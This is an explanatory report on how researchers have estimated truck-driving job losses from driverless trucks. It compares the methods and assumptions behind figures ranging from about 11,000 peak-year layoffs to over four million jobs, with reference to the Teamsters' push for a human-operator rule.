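# Job-loss estimates for driverless trucks in the Teamsters' campaign: what the studies found and how the figures were used

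## Why do estimates of the truck driving jobs at risk run from thousands to millions?

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, the main union of American truck drivers, wants a rule requiring a trained human operator aboard every heavy self-driving truck, and argues that hundreds of thousands of jobs depend on it. The developers of driverless trucks oppose the rule. Farrah (2023), writing as head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, promised that truck driver jobs "will stay an important part of our future". *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a one-page handout from the developer Torc, gives a figure of more than 240,000 truck driving job openings a year through 2033.

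Researchers' estimates of the harm to drivers range from about 11,000 layoffs in the worst year to more than four million jobs lost. Part of the gap comes from disagreement about what the technology will be able to do. More of it comes from differences in which drivers researchers count, how many years they cover, and whether they estimate jobs at risk, the net change in employment or layoffs.

### Level 4 and the highway

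The Society of Automotive Engineers grades self-driving systems by level. At Levels 1 and 2, the system assists a driver who stays in charge. At Level 3, the system and the driver trade control. A Level 4 system drives without any human aboard, but only on certain roads and in certain conditions. Level 5 would remove those limits. Groshen, Helper and colleagues (2018), in *Preparing U.S. Workers and Employers for an Autonomous Vehicle Future*, expected Levels 1 and 2 to have no effect on truckers' employment and Level 3 trucks to still need drivers. Level 4 is the first level at which a truck can run without a driver, so the number of jobs at risk depends heavily on which roads Level 4 trucks can use.

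Most developers have started with highways. Viscelli's report *Driverless?* (2018) draws on interviews with engineers, trucking firms, drivers and unions. Many of them expected trucks to drive themselves on the highway soon, but on local streets much later, perhaps by several decades. Local streets have pedestrians, cyclists, road work and unexpected events. Somebody also has to couple the trailer, fuel and inspect the truck, do the paperwork, talk to the customer and sometimes unload. Viscelli therefore thinks the most likely arrangement splits the trip. A local driver takes the trailer to a transfer hub, a yard near a highway exit. A driverless tractor hauls it down the highway, and another local driver collects it at the far end.

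Commercial driverless trucking has begun on a small scale. By May 2025, the developer Aurora was operating driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston, according to *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025), a slide presentation of a 2021 study that the US Department of Transportation sponsored.

The risk therefore falls mainly on long-haul drivers, who drive heavy trucks long distances, mostly on highways. Local drivers face much less risk, and the transfer hubs might increase demand for them.

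### Jobs can vanish without a layoff

A trucking company with 100 drivers might lose 10 each year to retirement or other occupations and normally hire 10 replacements. If it automates 8 positions one year, it needs 92 drivers. The departures leave it with 90, so it hires 2.

Job losses from automation can be correctly counted in different ways. Suppose automation replaces eight driving jobs at a company that forces nobody out. All eight count as jobs at risk, meaning existing positions that the technology could replace, whatever happens to the people who hold them, but a count of layoffs would be zero. If the company also opens five local positions at a transfer hub, the net change in employment is a loss of three jobs.

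In this example, eight people miss out on jobs they would have found at the company. Groshen and colleagues compare an unfilled vacancy to a chair taken away in musical chairs, since somebody is left out of the game even though nobody was sitting in the chair.

The speed of automation also changes the result. If the company automated 20 positions in one year, it would have 90 drivers left and need only 80, so it would lay off 10. If it spread the same 20 over three years, ordinary departures would cover the whole reduction.

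The example understates layoffs because it assumes that all the departures happen at the company that is automating. Suppose instead that the 100 drivers work for ten companies with ten drivers each, and that one driver leaves each company every year. If one company automates 8 positions, it needs only 2 of its 9 remaining drivers and lays off 7, while the other nine companies keep hiring. Departures across the industry still exceed lost positions, 10 to 8, but whether the seven soon find other driving jobs depends on where the vacancies are.

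Groshen and colleagues based their estimates on something like this second picture. They assumed that 10.5 percent of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year, and applied that rate only to the positions that disappear. If automation eliminates 10,000 jobs, they count 8,950 layoffs. The 2021 federal study uses the same rate but sets the job cuts against departures among all long-haul drivers, so its estimate peaks at only about 11,000 layoffs in a year. Groshen and colleagues considered counting workers as displaced only once the cuts exceeded all vacancies in the occupation, but rejected this as "certainly too strong" because drivers cannot move without friction to any opening in the country. They say their own method probably overstates layoffs, because it makes no allowance for employers and workers adjusting more easily when the cuts come slowly.

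The American Trucking Associations reported driver turnover of 95 percent for the third quarter of 2017, and Torc gives a figure above 70 percent. These rates are far higher than 10.5 percent because they include drivers who quit one carrier to drive for another. Such moves may spare a particular employer some layoffs, but they do not reduce the number of people who rely on truck driving for a living.

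The 240,000 yearly openings in Torc's handout are mostly vacancies left by these same departures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* gives a similar figure, 237,600 openings a year from 2024 to 2034, but the bureau projected that employment would grow by only 89,300 over the whole decade. About 96 percent of the openings would therefore come from replacing people who leave. They correspond to the imaginary company's ten yearly hires, and hiring is the first thing to fall when a company automates.

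Such projections also don't test how driverless trucks might affect jobs. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the bureau assumes that technology will advance about as it has in the past, and it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

### How many truck drivers are there?

Viscelli started from roughly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers and judged 294,000 of them to be at risk. The latest federal count, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), is close to his starting figure, at 2,062,040 drivers in May 2025. That count comes from a survey of employers, so it leaves out the self-employed, including many owner-operators, who drive a truck they own or lease. The bureau's broader figure for 2024 was 2,235,100 jobs, about 7 percent of them self-employed. The 2021 federal study used older statistics that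 add up to 1,800,310.

These totals differ by a few hundred thousand, more than all of Viscelli's at-risk group, but the mix of work they cover matters more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines the official category as anyone who drives a tractor-trailer or a truck with a capacity of at least 26,001 pounds, including tow trucks. Trucking companies employed 900,880 of these drivers in 2025, fewer than half, according to the bureau's *Truck Transportation*. Many of the others drive for wholesalers, manufacturers and builders. The category doesn't separate long-haul drivers from those who, for example, move gravel across town, so any count of the jobs highway automation could reach depends on an estimate of the long-haul share.

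### Where the millions came from

Early estimates mostly skipped that step. The figure of four million comes from the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), which used census survey data for 2010 to 2014 to count everyone whose occupation was driving. The total of 4,121,625 included 3,187,046 delivery and heavy-truck drivers, 596,213 bus drivers, and 338,366 taxi drivers and chauffeurs. The researchers then asked what would happen if vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere arrived quickly and eliminated those occupations.

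The center made clear in the title of its press release, *Over 4 Million Jobs Could Be Lost in Rapid Transition to Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), that its figure assumed a rapid transition. The figure is a reasonable count of people who drove for a living but a poor estimate for truckers, because more than 900,000 of the four million drove buses or taxis, and the researchers did not estimate how many of the remaining jobs a machine could do.

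An even larger number in circulation at the time came from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, which counted 15.5 million workers in 2015, about one in nine, in occupations that automated vehicles could affect "to varying degrees." This figure measures how many workers could be affected, not how many would lose their jobs. It includes people who drive as part of another job, such as visiting nurses, who would still have patients to care for if their cars drove themselves.

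Groshen and colleagues did more work than this. Their 2018 report, which they prepared for the group Securing America's Future Energy (SAFE), has a headline range of 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs over thirty years. They went through the occupations one at a time and multiplied the number of jobs in each by the share that SAFE's industry experts expected to disappear. For heavy-truck drivers the calculation was

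1,532,000 jobs × 60 to 65 percent = 919,000 to 996,000 jobs eliminated.

Once driverless cars and trucks have spread fully, heavy-truck drivers make up a little under two fifths of all the jobs eliminated. The rest include light-truck drivers (351,000 to 430,000), taxi drivers, school bus drivers, car mechanics and some police officers. Groshen and colleagues estimated a total of 1.4 to 2.6 million jobs eliminated by 2051, or 1.3 to 2.3 million after the deduction for turnover.

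The low end of the range depends heavily on the cutoff date. With full adoption, even the slowest combination of scenarios from Groshen, MacDuffie and colleagues would eliminate about 2.3 million jobs before the turnover deduction. Only 1.4 million of those losses fall within the study period, presumably because in the slow scenario trucks that can drive most routes alone do not arrive until the 2040s. The cuts peak at about 100,000 jobs a year. *Is a Driverless Future Also Jobless?*, their 2019 paper, placed that peak between the late 2040s and the early 2050s. For heavy-truck drivers in the years up to 2030, the 2018 report found that direct job losses "may be quite limited", so a reader could take either a very large number or a very small one from the same document.

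The large estimate depends on shares that Groshen and colleagues call "admittedly speculative". Changing the share for heavy trucks alone by ten percentage points would move the result by about 150,000 jobs. They also left out any jobs that cheaper transport might create, so their range is not a forecast of net employment.

### Gittleman and Monaco's objections

In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, argued that estimates in the millions were exaggerated, partly because people had misread the occupational categories. Federal statistics group heavy-truck drivers with light-truck drivers and "driver/sales workers", who sell goods as well as deliver them. That group had 3,454,520 jobs in May 2025. Using this figure as the number of long-distance truckers wrongly includes nearly 1.4 million people who mostly make local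 deliveries in smaller vehicles, as well as the local drivers of heavy trucks.

Truck drivers also do more than drive. In *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, Gittleman and Monaco (2019) list checking the vehicle, securing the cargo, keeping logs and serving customers, and argue that many such tasks are nowhere near automation. Groshen and colleagues cite an estimate from Viscelli's earlier work that drivers at J.B. Hunt, a large carrier, spent only about half their working time driving.

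This argument is good for truckers in general but weaker for long-haul drivers. In truckload freight, where one customer fills the trailer, Viscelli found that long-haul drivers rarely load or unload. In less-than-truckload freight, where a carrier combines several customers' goods in one trailer, drivers on the highway leg rarely do much besides drive. With transfer hubs, a local driver or yard worker could take over most of the remaining tasks, so the long-haul driver could lose the job even though those tasks would still need a person.

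Their other reason was regulation. The rules on how trucks may operate are complex, and together with the limits of the technology they make some kinds of trucking much easier to automate than others. For instance, drivers who carry hazardous materials need a special endorsement, which requires an extra test and a background check, and oversized loads have separate rules. It is hard to say how long such rules will protect drivers, since legislators can loosen them or tighten them, as the Teamsters propose to do by requiring a human operator.

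Gittleman and Monaco still called the risk of job loss "very real" and expected it to fall first on long-haul drivers, particularly those at companies that carry other firms' freight for hire. Long-haul drivers are a minority of truckers, but according to Groshen and colleagues, an October 2017 draft of Gittleman and Monaco's paper put the number of drivers most likely to be affected at 310,000.

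## How did Viscelli arrive at 294,000 jobs?

Viscelli's 294,000 is close to that draft figure, but he used a different method, estimating the number of drivers from trucking companies' revenues. He is a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who drove trucks while researching an earlier book on the trade. Working Partnerships USA, a Silicon Valley community group that campaigns for better jobs, commissioned *Driverless?* together with a labor research center at the University of California, Berkeley. The Ford, Kellogg and Open Society foundations funded the larger project that included the report. Viscelli had also worked as a consultant for Uber's self-driving unit and other developers, and he states that none of them paid for the research.

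### Six ways to use a self-driving truck

Over about a year of interviews, which included the Teamsters, Viscelli put together six scenarios for how carriers might use the technology:

- Platooning. Every truck has a driver, but electronics link their speed and braking so that they can follow closely and save fuel.
- Human-led platooning. One driver leads a line of trucks with nobody aboard.
- Remote driving. The truck drives itself on the highway, and an operator in a control center steers it through local streets.
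- Autopilot. The driver handles local streets and sleeps in the cab on the highway.
- Exit to exit. Driverless trucks run between transfer hubs, and local drivers cover both ends.
- Facility to facility. Driverless trucks go all the way between warehouses or terminals that lie close to a highway.

Viscelli based his job estimate on the exit-to-exit model, which he thought most likely, with some facility-to-facility service to follow. Several developers were already aiming for the exit-to-exit model, which saves time as well as wages. A 1,000-mile run at an average of 50 miles an hour takes 20 hours of driving. A driver can legally drive for only 11 hours before a 10-hour break, so one driver needs at least 30 hours for the trip. A driverless truck could cover the distance in 20 hours, plus the time it takes to swap trailers.

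### From revenue to drivers

No public dataset shows how many people haul each kind of freight, so Viscelli combined figures from two trade publications. Transport Topics lists the largest carriers' revenue by segment, and Commercial Carrier Journal lists how many drivers each company uses. He picked carriers that haul almost entirely one kind of freight, divided their revenue by their number of drivers, and applied the result to the whole segment. For dry vans, the standard unrefrigerated box trailers, he used five carriers with a combined $1.5 billion in revenue and 8,619 drivers, or about $174,000 per driver.

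| Segment | Revenue of large carriers | Revenue per driver | Drivers | Jobs at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload, dry van | $30.5 billion | $174,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Truckload, refrigerated | $7.6 billion | $209,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Less-than-truckload | $33.7 billion | $266,000 | 127,000 | 51,000 |
| Parcel | not used | not used | not used | 32,000 |
| Total | | | | 294,000 |

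In the less-than-truckload sector, Viscelli counted only linehaul drivers, who drive the highway leg between two terminals. He estimated that they made up 40 percent of the sector's drivers. Most of the others collect and deliver freight locally.

Viscelli used a different method for parcel because UPS and FedEx have too many other lines of business for their revenue per driver to be very informative. He took each company's count of tractors and subtracted those he thought it used for less-than-truckload freight. That left about 23,000 tractors at UPS and 9,000 at FedEx, and he counted one job per tractor.

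### How solid is the number?

The dry van estimate depends on which carriers are in the sample. Viscelli left out a sixth carrier, Heartland Express, because it reported fewer drivers than trucks and oddly low revenue per driver, which made him suspect a mistake. Including Heartland lowers revenue per driver to $152,754 and raises the number of jobs at risk from 175,000 to about 200,000. He was less strict with the refrigerated carriers. Three of the five he used also reported fewer drivers than tractors, and without them the refrigerated estimate would be about 43,000 instead of 36,000.

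Viscelli estimated from conversations with drivers and company insiders that 40 percent of less-than-truckload drivers work in linehaul. The share may be as high as 45 percent at some carriers and only 20 to 25 percent at others. Viscelli called 40 percent conservative, but it is near the top of that range. At 25 percent, the estimate for less-than-truckload would fall from 51,000 to 32,000.

Viscelli had doubts about the parcel figure, since FedEx might use its 9,000 tractors for short trips to airports, which would make them poor candidates for automation. Counting one job per tractor is also crude, because a tractor that runs day and night needs more than one driver. As a check, he cited federal data showing about 29,880 heavy-truck drivers in courier and express delivery.

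The total is about 260,000 jobs if all these choices are made to lower it, and about 330,000 if they are all made to raise it. The estimate is therefore fairly stable under these choices, and which drivers should be counted is a bigger question.

Viscelli counted truckload drivers only at the 86 dry van and 32 refrigerated carriers on the trade lists, because he thought small firms would struggle to buy driverless trucks and learn to run them. He included the drivers at 38 of the 86 dry van carriers even though he doubted those carriers could do so either. But a small carrier's drivers can lose their work to a competitor's driverless trucks even if their own employer never buys one. Viscelli expected driverless service to eventually replace most long-haul dry van and refrigerated trucking, which would affect many carriers too small for the lists.

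He also left out private fleets, such as Walmart's, which carry their own company's goods. Most of their drivers run from distribution centers to stores, do a good deal of city driving, and often unload the truck. He thought some of these companies might eventually hire driverless carriers instead, but he gave no figure for this. But he did not subtract truckload drivers on shorter regional routes, where swapping trailers twice may not be worth the trouble.

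### A check from shipment data

A 2022 study used shipment data to estimate operator-hours, the hours that drivers need to move freight. The data covered nearly 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles from the federal Commodity Flow Survey for 2017. The study split the routes, mostly with Google Maps, into highway stretches with average speeds of at least 50 miles an hour and slower urban stretches. It then estimated the driving hours for each part and scaled the results up to all such shipments.

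The share of long-haul operator-hours affected depends heavily on where and when driverless trucks can run. If they operated only within and between sunny southern states, they would affect 10 percent of those hours. Adding the rest of the country from April to September brings the share above half. Trips of more than 500 miles in the colder months add 33 percentage points, and the share reaches 94 percent if all highway driving is automated in all conditions. If the trucks couldn't handle snow, carriers would still need drivers every winter, so automating half the hours would not eliminate half the jobs.

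The 94 percent covers shippers' own fleets, small carriers and specialized freight, most of which Viscelli left out, and this is the main reason the study can produce a larger number than his. The researchers did not estimate job losses directly but suggested that 30,000 to more than 500,000 jobs might be affected. The top of that range is 94 percent of about 550,000 long-haul drivers, a slightly higher driver count than the 528,000 in the 2021 federal study.

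The low estimate is 10 percent of about 300,000. The researchers seem to have misread Viscelli's figure, citing it as an estimate of all long-haul drivers when it covers only the jobs he thought were at risk. Taking 94 percent of it would apply the same kind of deduction twice.

Their method also tends to raise the highway share. On trips too long for one day, they counted the required 10-hour breaks as operator-hours. A trip with 15 hours of highway driving and one hour in town is 94 percent highway by driving time, but 96 percent by their method, which assigns 25 of 26 hours to the highway. More importantly, they left out waiting, loading and paperwork, which mostly happen at the ends of a trip and would stay with local drivers. Their 94 percent estimate is therefore a better guide to how much long-haul driving happens on highways than to how many jobs would disappear.

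### Why the split matters to the union

Of the 294,000 jobs, 211,000 are in truckload and 83,000 are in less-than-truckload and parcel linehaul. The Teamsters represent drivers at UPS and the largest less-than-truckload carriers, but Viscelli found little or no union presence in truckload, so most of the 294,000 jobs are not union jobs. Coverage sometimes obscured this. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Self-Driving Trucks Could Put Best-Paying Jobs at Risk* (2018) said self-driving trucks would mainly affect less-than-truckload jobs, which are about a sixth of the total.

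The 83,000 jobs are among the best in trucking. Viscelli gives average yearly pay of $69,208 for less-than-truckload linehaul and $59,660 for parcel, compared with $46,641 for dry van truckload and $53,690 for refrigerated. Most of these figures come from a 2014 industry survey, so they are useful mainly for comparison. Annual turnover was 7 percent at less-than-truckload carriers. At one large truckload carrier, half the newly hired drivers left within about 27 weeks.

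Viscelli points out that the union drivers are older and tend to retire early, and that many would be gone before driverless trucks became common. Others could move to local pickup and delivery at the same kind of carrier, for about $9,600 a year less. The union could therefore lose tens of thousands of well-paid positions with comparatively few layoffs, even though low turnover makes it harder for a carrier to shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled.

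The truckload jobs are worse, with long hours and weeks away from home, but they pay better than much of the work open to people without a college degree. Viscelli thinks tens of thousands of truckload drivers have experience, earn above-average wages and want to keep their jobs. Many live in rural areas, far from the better trucking jobs.

### More jobs, but worse ones

Viscelli expected trucking and delivery to gain jobs overall. He forecast more than 100,000 new driving jobs around the transfer hubs, and several hundred thousand in local trucking and home delivery within 25 years. He did not derive these numbers the way he derived the 294,000. Much of the growth would come from online shopping, which doesn't depend on driverless trucks.

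The operator-hours researchers were more doubtful. They calculated that even if cheaper transport increased demand for trucking by 50 percent, the share of hours at risk would fall only from 94 to 89 percent, because little of a long trip takes place in town. This is evidence against developers' promises that short-haul driving will make up for the lost highway work. It is weaker evidence against Viscelli's forecast, because the researchers did not count home delivery or the time local drivers would spend waiting at hubs.

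Viscelli worried most about the quality of the new jobs. He expected work at the hubs to resemble hauling containers from seaports, where more than 80 percent of drivers are contractors and the average week is 59 hours. Employees there earned about $35,000 a year and contractors $28,783 before taxes. Local hauling is cheap to enter because an old truck will do, and carriers can shift the cost of the truck and of unpaid waiting onto the driver. The few drivers interviewed for the operator-hours study had similar concerns. Most found short trips unattractive because truckers usually earn by the mile and short trips involve more unpaid waiting.

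This forecast depends on bargaining power as much as technology, and it could be wrong if hub operators hired employees on hourly pay. To bring that about, Viscelli proposed stricter rules on who counts as a contractor, pay for all working time, and state wage boards to set standards for the trade. He also proposed a council of unions, companies and officials to plan retraining and early retirement, which a per-mile tax on driverless trucks could help fund.

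Viscelli preferred human-led platooning, in which a well-paid driver leads several trucks with nobody aboard and deals with bad weather, breakdowns and security. This would still eliminate jobs, though fewer than exit-to-exit trucking, and Viscelli was trying to improve the jobs that remained. The rule the Teamsters want would forbid such platoons because it would require a human operator in every truck.

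Viscelli conceded that most Silicon Valley developers were not seriously pursuing human-led platoons. D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) compared driverless trucks, platooning and driver assistance in *Autonomous Trucking* and concluded that people will remain integral to all three. Their conclusion includes driverless trucks, so it is not evidence that people will be in the cab.

### Twenty-five years or ten?

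Viscelli spread the losses over as long as 25 years and thought significant effects on jobs were unlikely in the first ten. His timetable had pilot projects in the first three years. Between years three and seven, a few carriers would start regular service on Interstate 10 in the Southwest. By year ten there would be several thousand driverless trucks, mostly in the South. They would spread nationally between years ten and fifteen, at first only in some seasons, and replace most long-haul truckload and less-than-truckload linehaul driving by year 25. He described this as the most aggressive schedule he could realistically envision.

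Press accounts differed on when the jobs might be lost. AASHTO Journal, which serves state transportation officials, reported that driverless trucks could replace the 294,000 jobs "over the next decade". SupplyChainBrain's *Self-Driving Technology Threatens Nearly 300,000 Trucking Jobs, Report Says* (2018), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, kept the 25-year period. Overdrive's *Autonomous trucks to steal some driving jobs, create others*, written for truckers, reported that Viscelli had offered no timeline.

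Spread evenly, 294,000 lost jobs would be about 12,000 a year over 25 years, or more than 29,000 a year over ten. But Viscelli expected most of the losses to come in the last ten to fifteen years of the 25-year period, so the yearly number would be well above 12,000 once they began.

Driverless trucks are so far behind Viscelli's schedule, which postpones the job losses but doesn't change how many jobs are at risk. Aurora's Texas service, the country's first according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Debuts First Driverless Trucking Service in US*, began only around the time his second stage was due to end. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) found that companies were moving into commercial service but that unanswered questions could slow them considerably.

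### Has Viscelli changed his mind?

Viscelli does not appear to have published a new estimate. In April 2022, he told Fortune that driverless truck technology was "a marathon, not a sprint" and that he would not bet against it.

Viscelli also remained concerned about job quality. In FreightWaves' *'When rates really suck and drivers take it on the chin'*, an undated interview from after the report, he argued that automation takes skill out of the job and will probably lower wages. He expected only the lead driver of a platoon to gain much skill. He again used the ports as his model for local work, and called for minimum standards for wages, hours and conditions. His comments on trucking in September 2026 were about the record price of diesel.

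## How could a federal study foresee almost no layoffs?

In the federal study *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) considered far more jobs at risk than Viscelli did, but their highest estimate of layoffs in any one year was about 11,000. They expected no layoffs unless carriers adopted driverless trucks very quickly.

Researchers at the Volpe Center, a Department of Transportation research center in Massachusetts, and at Victoria University in Melbourne wrote *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking*. The department sponsored the study, but the study carries a notice that its views are not the department's official position. The department's report to Congress on automation and the trucking and bus workforce, also from January 2021, is a separate document. According to the study, work on that report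 had shown that much had been written about lost jobs but little about benefits to the wider economy. The study was meant to fill that gap, and layoffs were only one of the subjects it covered.

### A model of the whole economy

Waschik and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations that represents the whole American economy. Companies in the model choose the cheapest mix of workers and equipment, households spend what they earn, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. The researchers ran the model without driverless trucks as a baseline, ran it again with cheaper long-haul trucking, and compared the results.

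In the second run, each driverless truck saves a driver's pay and 5.22 percent of the fuel. It also cuts the cost of owning trucks by 45 percent, mainly because it can run almost nonstop. The equipment adds $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and $50,000 later.

Nobody knew how quickly carriers would buy driverless trucks, so the researchers modeled fast, medium and slow adoption, and called the fast path "very optimistic". Ten years after the technology becomes available, driverless trucks make up 75 percent of new purchases on the fast path, 48 percent on the medium path and 19 percent on the slow path.

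Driverless trucks' share of the fleet grows more slowly than their share of new purchases. Long-haul trucks last about nine years, so carriers replace only about a ninth of them each year. Even in the fast-adoption scenario, only about 41 percent of the fleet is driverless after ten years. The share is capped at 81.4 percent because the researchers expected trucks carrying some loads, such as hazardous materials and high-value goods, to still have a person aboard.

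### More jobs at risk than in Viscelli's report

To count long-haul drivers, Waschik and colleagues started with the 880,710 heavy-truck drivers at trucking companies in 2017 and the 919,600 who worked for other employers. A federal survey of trucks suggested that about 51.5 percent of the first group and 8.1 percent of the second drove long-haul, which they defined as a range of more than 200 miles. This gave

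453,773 + 74,718 = 528,491 long-haul drivers.

They described all of these jobs as at risk. The total is 80 percent higher than Viscelli's 294,000, mostly because it includes the carriers and private fleets that he left out. Even with the 81.4 percent ceiling applied, driverless trucks could replace about 430,000 positions.

### The layoff formula

The researchers then calculated how many long-haul drivers carriers would hire each year:

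hiring = change in employment + 10.5 percent of last year's employment.

In the baseline, employment grows by 10,343, from 559,027 in Year 0 to 569,370 in Year 1. Carriers also replace the 58,698 drivers who leave the occupation that year, so they hire 69,041 in total. The Year 0 figure is above 528,491 because the model allows for growth after 2017.

If the formula gives a negative number, carriers have too many drivers even after the year's departures, and the researchers count the excess as layoffs. This happens only when employment falls by more than 10.5 percent in a single year.

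Such a steep fall comes late on the fast path. In a hypothetical industry with 1,000 drivers, carriers convert 80 trucks a year. In the first year, 105 drivers leave and 80 jobs disappear, so carriers still hire 25 people. Once only 600 drivers remain, 63 leave in a year but 80 jobs disappear, so carriers lay off 17. Carriers still convert 80 trucks a year, but each conversion now removes a larger share of the remaining jobs. In the study, growing demand for freight delays the start of layoffs.

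On the medium and slow paths, hiring stays positive for all thirty years. On the fast path, it turns negative in Year 10 and stays negative for five years. Layoffs peak at about 11,300 in Year 11, so the five-year total must be below 57,000. Hiring recovers once the fleet nears the ceiling and conversions slow down.

Waschik and colleagues put peak layoffs at 1.7 percent of the long-haul workforce, but they divide by baseline employment, the number of drivers there would have been without automation. At the peak, driverless trucks would already have replaced 40 to 50 percent of those drivers, so the layoffs would be about 3 percent of the people still driving.

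### Few layoffs, but most of the jobs gone

The study's hiring figures suggest that roughly 185,000 long-haul drivers would be left at the end of the fast path, though the study doesn't give a total itself. Carriers hire about 22,800 drivers in Year 30 of that path. If employment is then growing by 1.8 percent a year, the study's average forecast for growth in truck traffic, those hires equal 12.3 percent of the workforce.

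The ceiling gives a slightly lower figure. Baseline hiring of just under 111,000 in Year 30 implies about 900,000 drivers without automation. If 18.6 percent of trucks still need a driver, about 170,000 drivers would remain. By either method, roughly two-thirds of the initial 559,027 positions would be gone.

The other paths reach nearly the same level by Year 30, when 77 percent of the fleet is driverless on the medium path and 72 percent on the slow path. Even the slow path would therefore eliminate more than half of the original positions, with no layoffs as the study defines them. Companies would instead hire fewer drivers, with about 88,000 fewer openings in Year 30 of the fast path than in the baseline.

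### What the extra jobs mean

Waschik and colleagues also estimated that driverless trucks would increase total US employment by 26,400 jobs on the slow path and 35,100 on the fast path, after allowing for the lost driving jobs. Their summary gives these figures as jobs "per year on average", which means that total employment would be higher than in the baseline by that amount in an average year, not that this many new jobs would be added every year.

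In the model, employment on the fast path peaks at almost 0.05 percent above the baseline in Year 12, then falls most of the way back. The figure of 35,100 jobs therefore can't mean that the economy adds that many every year, since that would produce more than a million extra jobs after thirty years.

Employment drifts back because the researchers fixed the supply of labor in advance, using forecasts of population and of the share of people who work. When employers want more workers than that, wages rise until the extra demand disappears, so the lasting gains are in income. Average earnings rise by $203 a year on the slow path and $267 on the fast path, and the economy is at least 0.3 percent larger by Year 30.

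The model also treats all workers as part of a single labor market, so it can't show whether a 55-year-old driver in a small town would find another job, or what that job would pay. The rise in average earnings is consistent with large losses for some drivers.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The layoff estimate is very sensitive to turnover. When layoffs peak, there would be roughly 340,000 to 400,000 long-haul drivers, so each percentage point drop in turnover would add about 3,500 to 4,000 layoffs. If 8 percent of drivers left each year instead of 10.5 percent, peak layoffs would nearly double. People tend to hold on to their jobs when openings are scarce, so turnover might fall just as carriers were cutting positions. It could also rise if young people avoided the occupation, leaving an older workforce closer to retirement.

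The nine-year replacement cycle matters just as much because it limits how fast jobs can disappear. But a carrier that could cut its ownership costs by 45 percent would have a strong reason to replace its trucks early. A driverless truck that runs almost nonstop could also do the work of more than one driver. The researchers counted the longer hours as a saving on equipment but based the labor saving on the share of trucks converted. If one new truck replaced two drivers, employment would fall faster than they projected.

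The study also leaves out owner-operators because the industry data don't identify them. If an owner-operator's customers switch to driverless trucks, the study doesn't count the lost work as a layoff.

The long-haul shares come from a 2002 survey, so the estimated number of long-haul drivers could be far from correct. Such an error would matter less for the main conclusion, because it would change layoffs and departures by about the same percentage.

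Waschik and colleagues argued that laid-off drivers should be able to move into short-haul trucking. At the same 10.5 percent turnover rate, short-haul trucking would have 133,541 vacancies a year, almost twelve times the peak in layoffs. But many other people would want those jobs, including people who would otherwise have gone into long-haul driving. The comparison also leaves out pay and location. But the researchers did not count any new local work at transfer hubs, which would make it easier for drivers to switch.

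The federal study's only sensitivity test halved annual economic growth, from 2.4 to 1.2 percent, along with the growth in truck traffic. On the fast path, peak layoffs rose only from about 11,300 to 12,300. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on strong economic growth, but the study did not test lower turnover or faster replacement of trucks.

### California and the later versions

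The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, hosts a California version of the study on its website. That version, *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in California using USAGE-Hwy* (Waschik, 2021), updated the national model and then divided the results among the states according to their industries and trade. Another national version, *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022), came out a few months later.

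| National results | Waschik and colleagues | Waschik | Taylor and Waschik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | 528,491 | 539,219 | 539,219 |
| Ceiling on automation | 81.4% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Peak layoffs, fast path | about 11,300 | about 11,600 | almost 10,000 |
| Average extra jobs, slow to fast path | 26,400 to 35,100 | 15,200 to 23,700 | 35,800 to 48,300 |

The layoff estimates are close to one another, as expected from models that share the same turnover rate and replacement cycle. The estimates of extra jobs deserve less confidence because they vary by a factor of two, even though the assumptions about trucking hardly changed.

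Waschik estimated that California would gain 2,394 jobs on the fast path, or 0.010 percent, less than half the national percentage gain he used for comparison. He also concluded that the state could expect no layoffs on any of the three paths. His California results cover total employment and output but don't include a separate hiring calculation for the state's long-haul drivers. If he is right about layoffs, all 11,600 in the worst year would have to happen in other states, and he doesn't explain why.

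The small change in the ceiling is less reassuring than it looks, because neither of the estimates behind it measures the share of long-haul trucks that could run without a driver. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that machines could take over 81.4 percent of heavy-truck drivers' working time. Taylor and Waschik rounded that to 80 percent partly because another study had put the probability of computerizing the occupation at 79 percent.

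Taylor and Waschik also found that cheaper trucking would take business from the railroads, whose output would be about 10 percent below the baseline by 2050. Their layoff figures cover only long-haul truck drivers and so exclude any railroad job losses.

### How many trucks are driverless now?

Year 1 in the study is the first year the technology is commercially available. If year 1 was 2025, when Aurora began its Texas service, the layoffs on the fast path would come between 2034 and 2038.

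Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, put Aurora's total at 440,000 miles by June. An ordinary long-haul truck covers about a million miles in nine years, so Aurora's total is roughly what four such trucks drive in a year.

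Kodiak, another developer, had 37 driverless trucks working for customers at the end of September, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). They had completed about 58,000 paid hours. Kodiak's driverless service carries sand for an energy company in the Permian Basin oilfields and began on private roads, so it is weak evidence about long-haul jobs.

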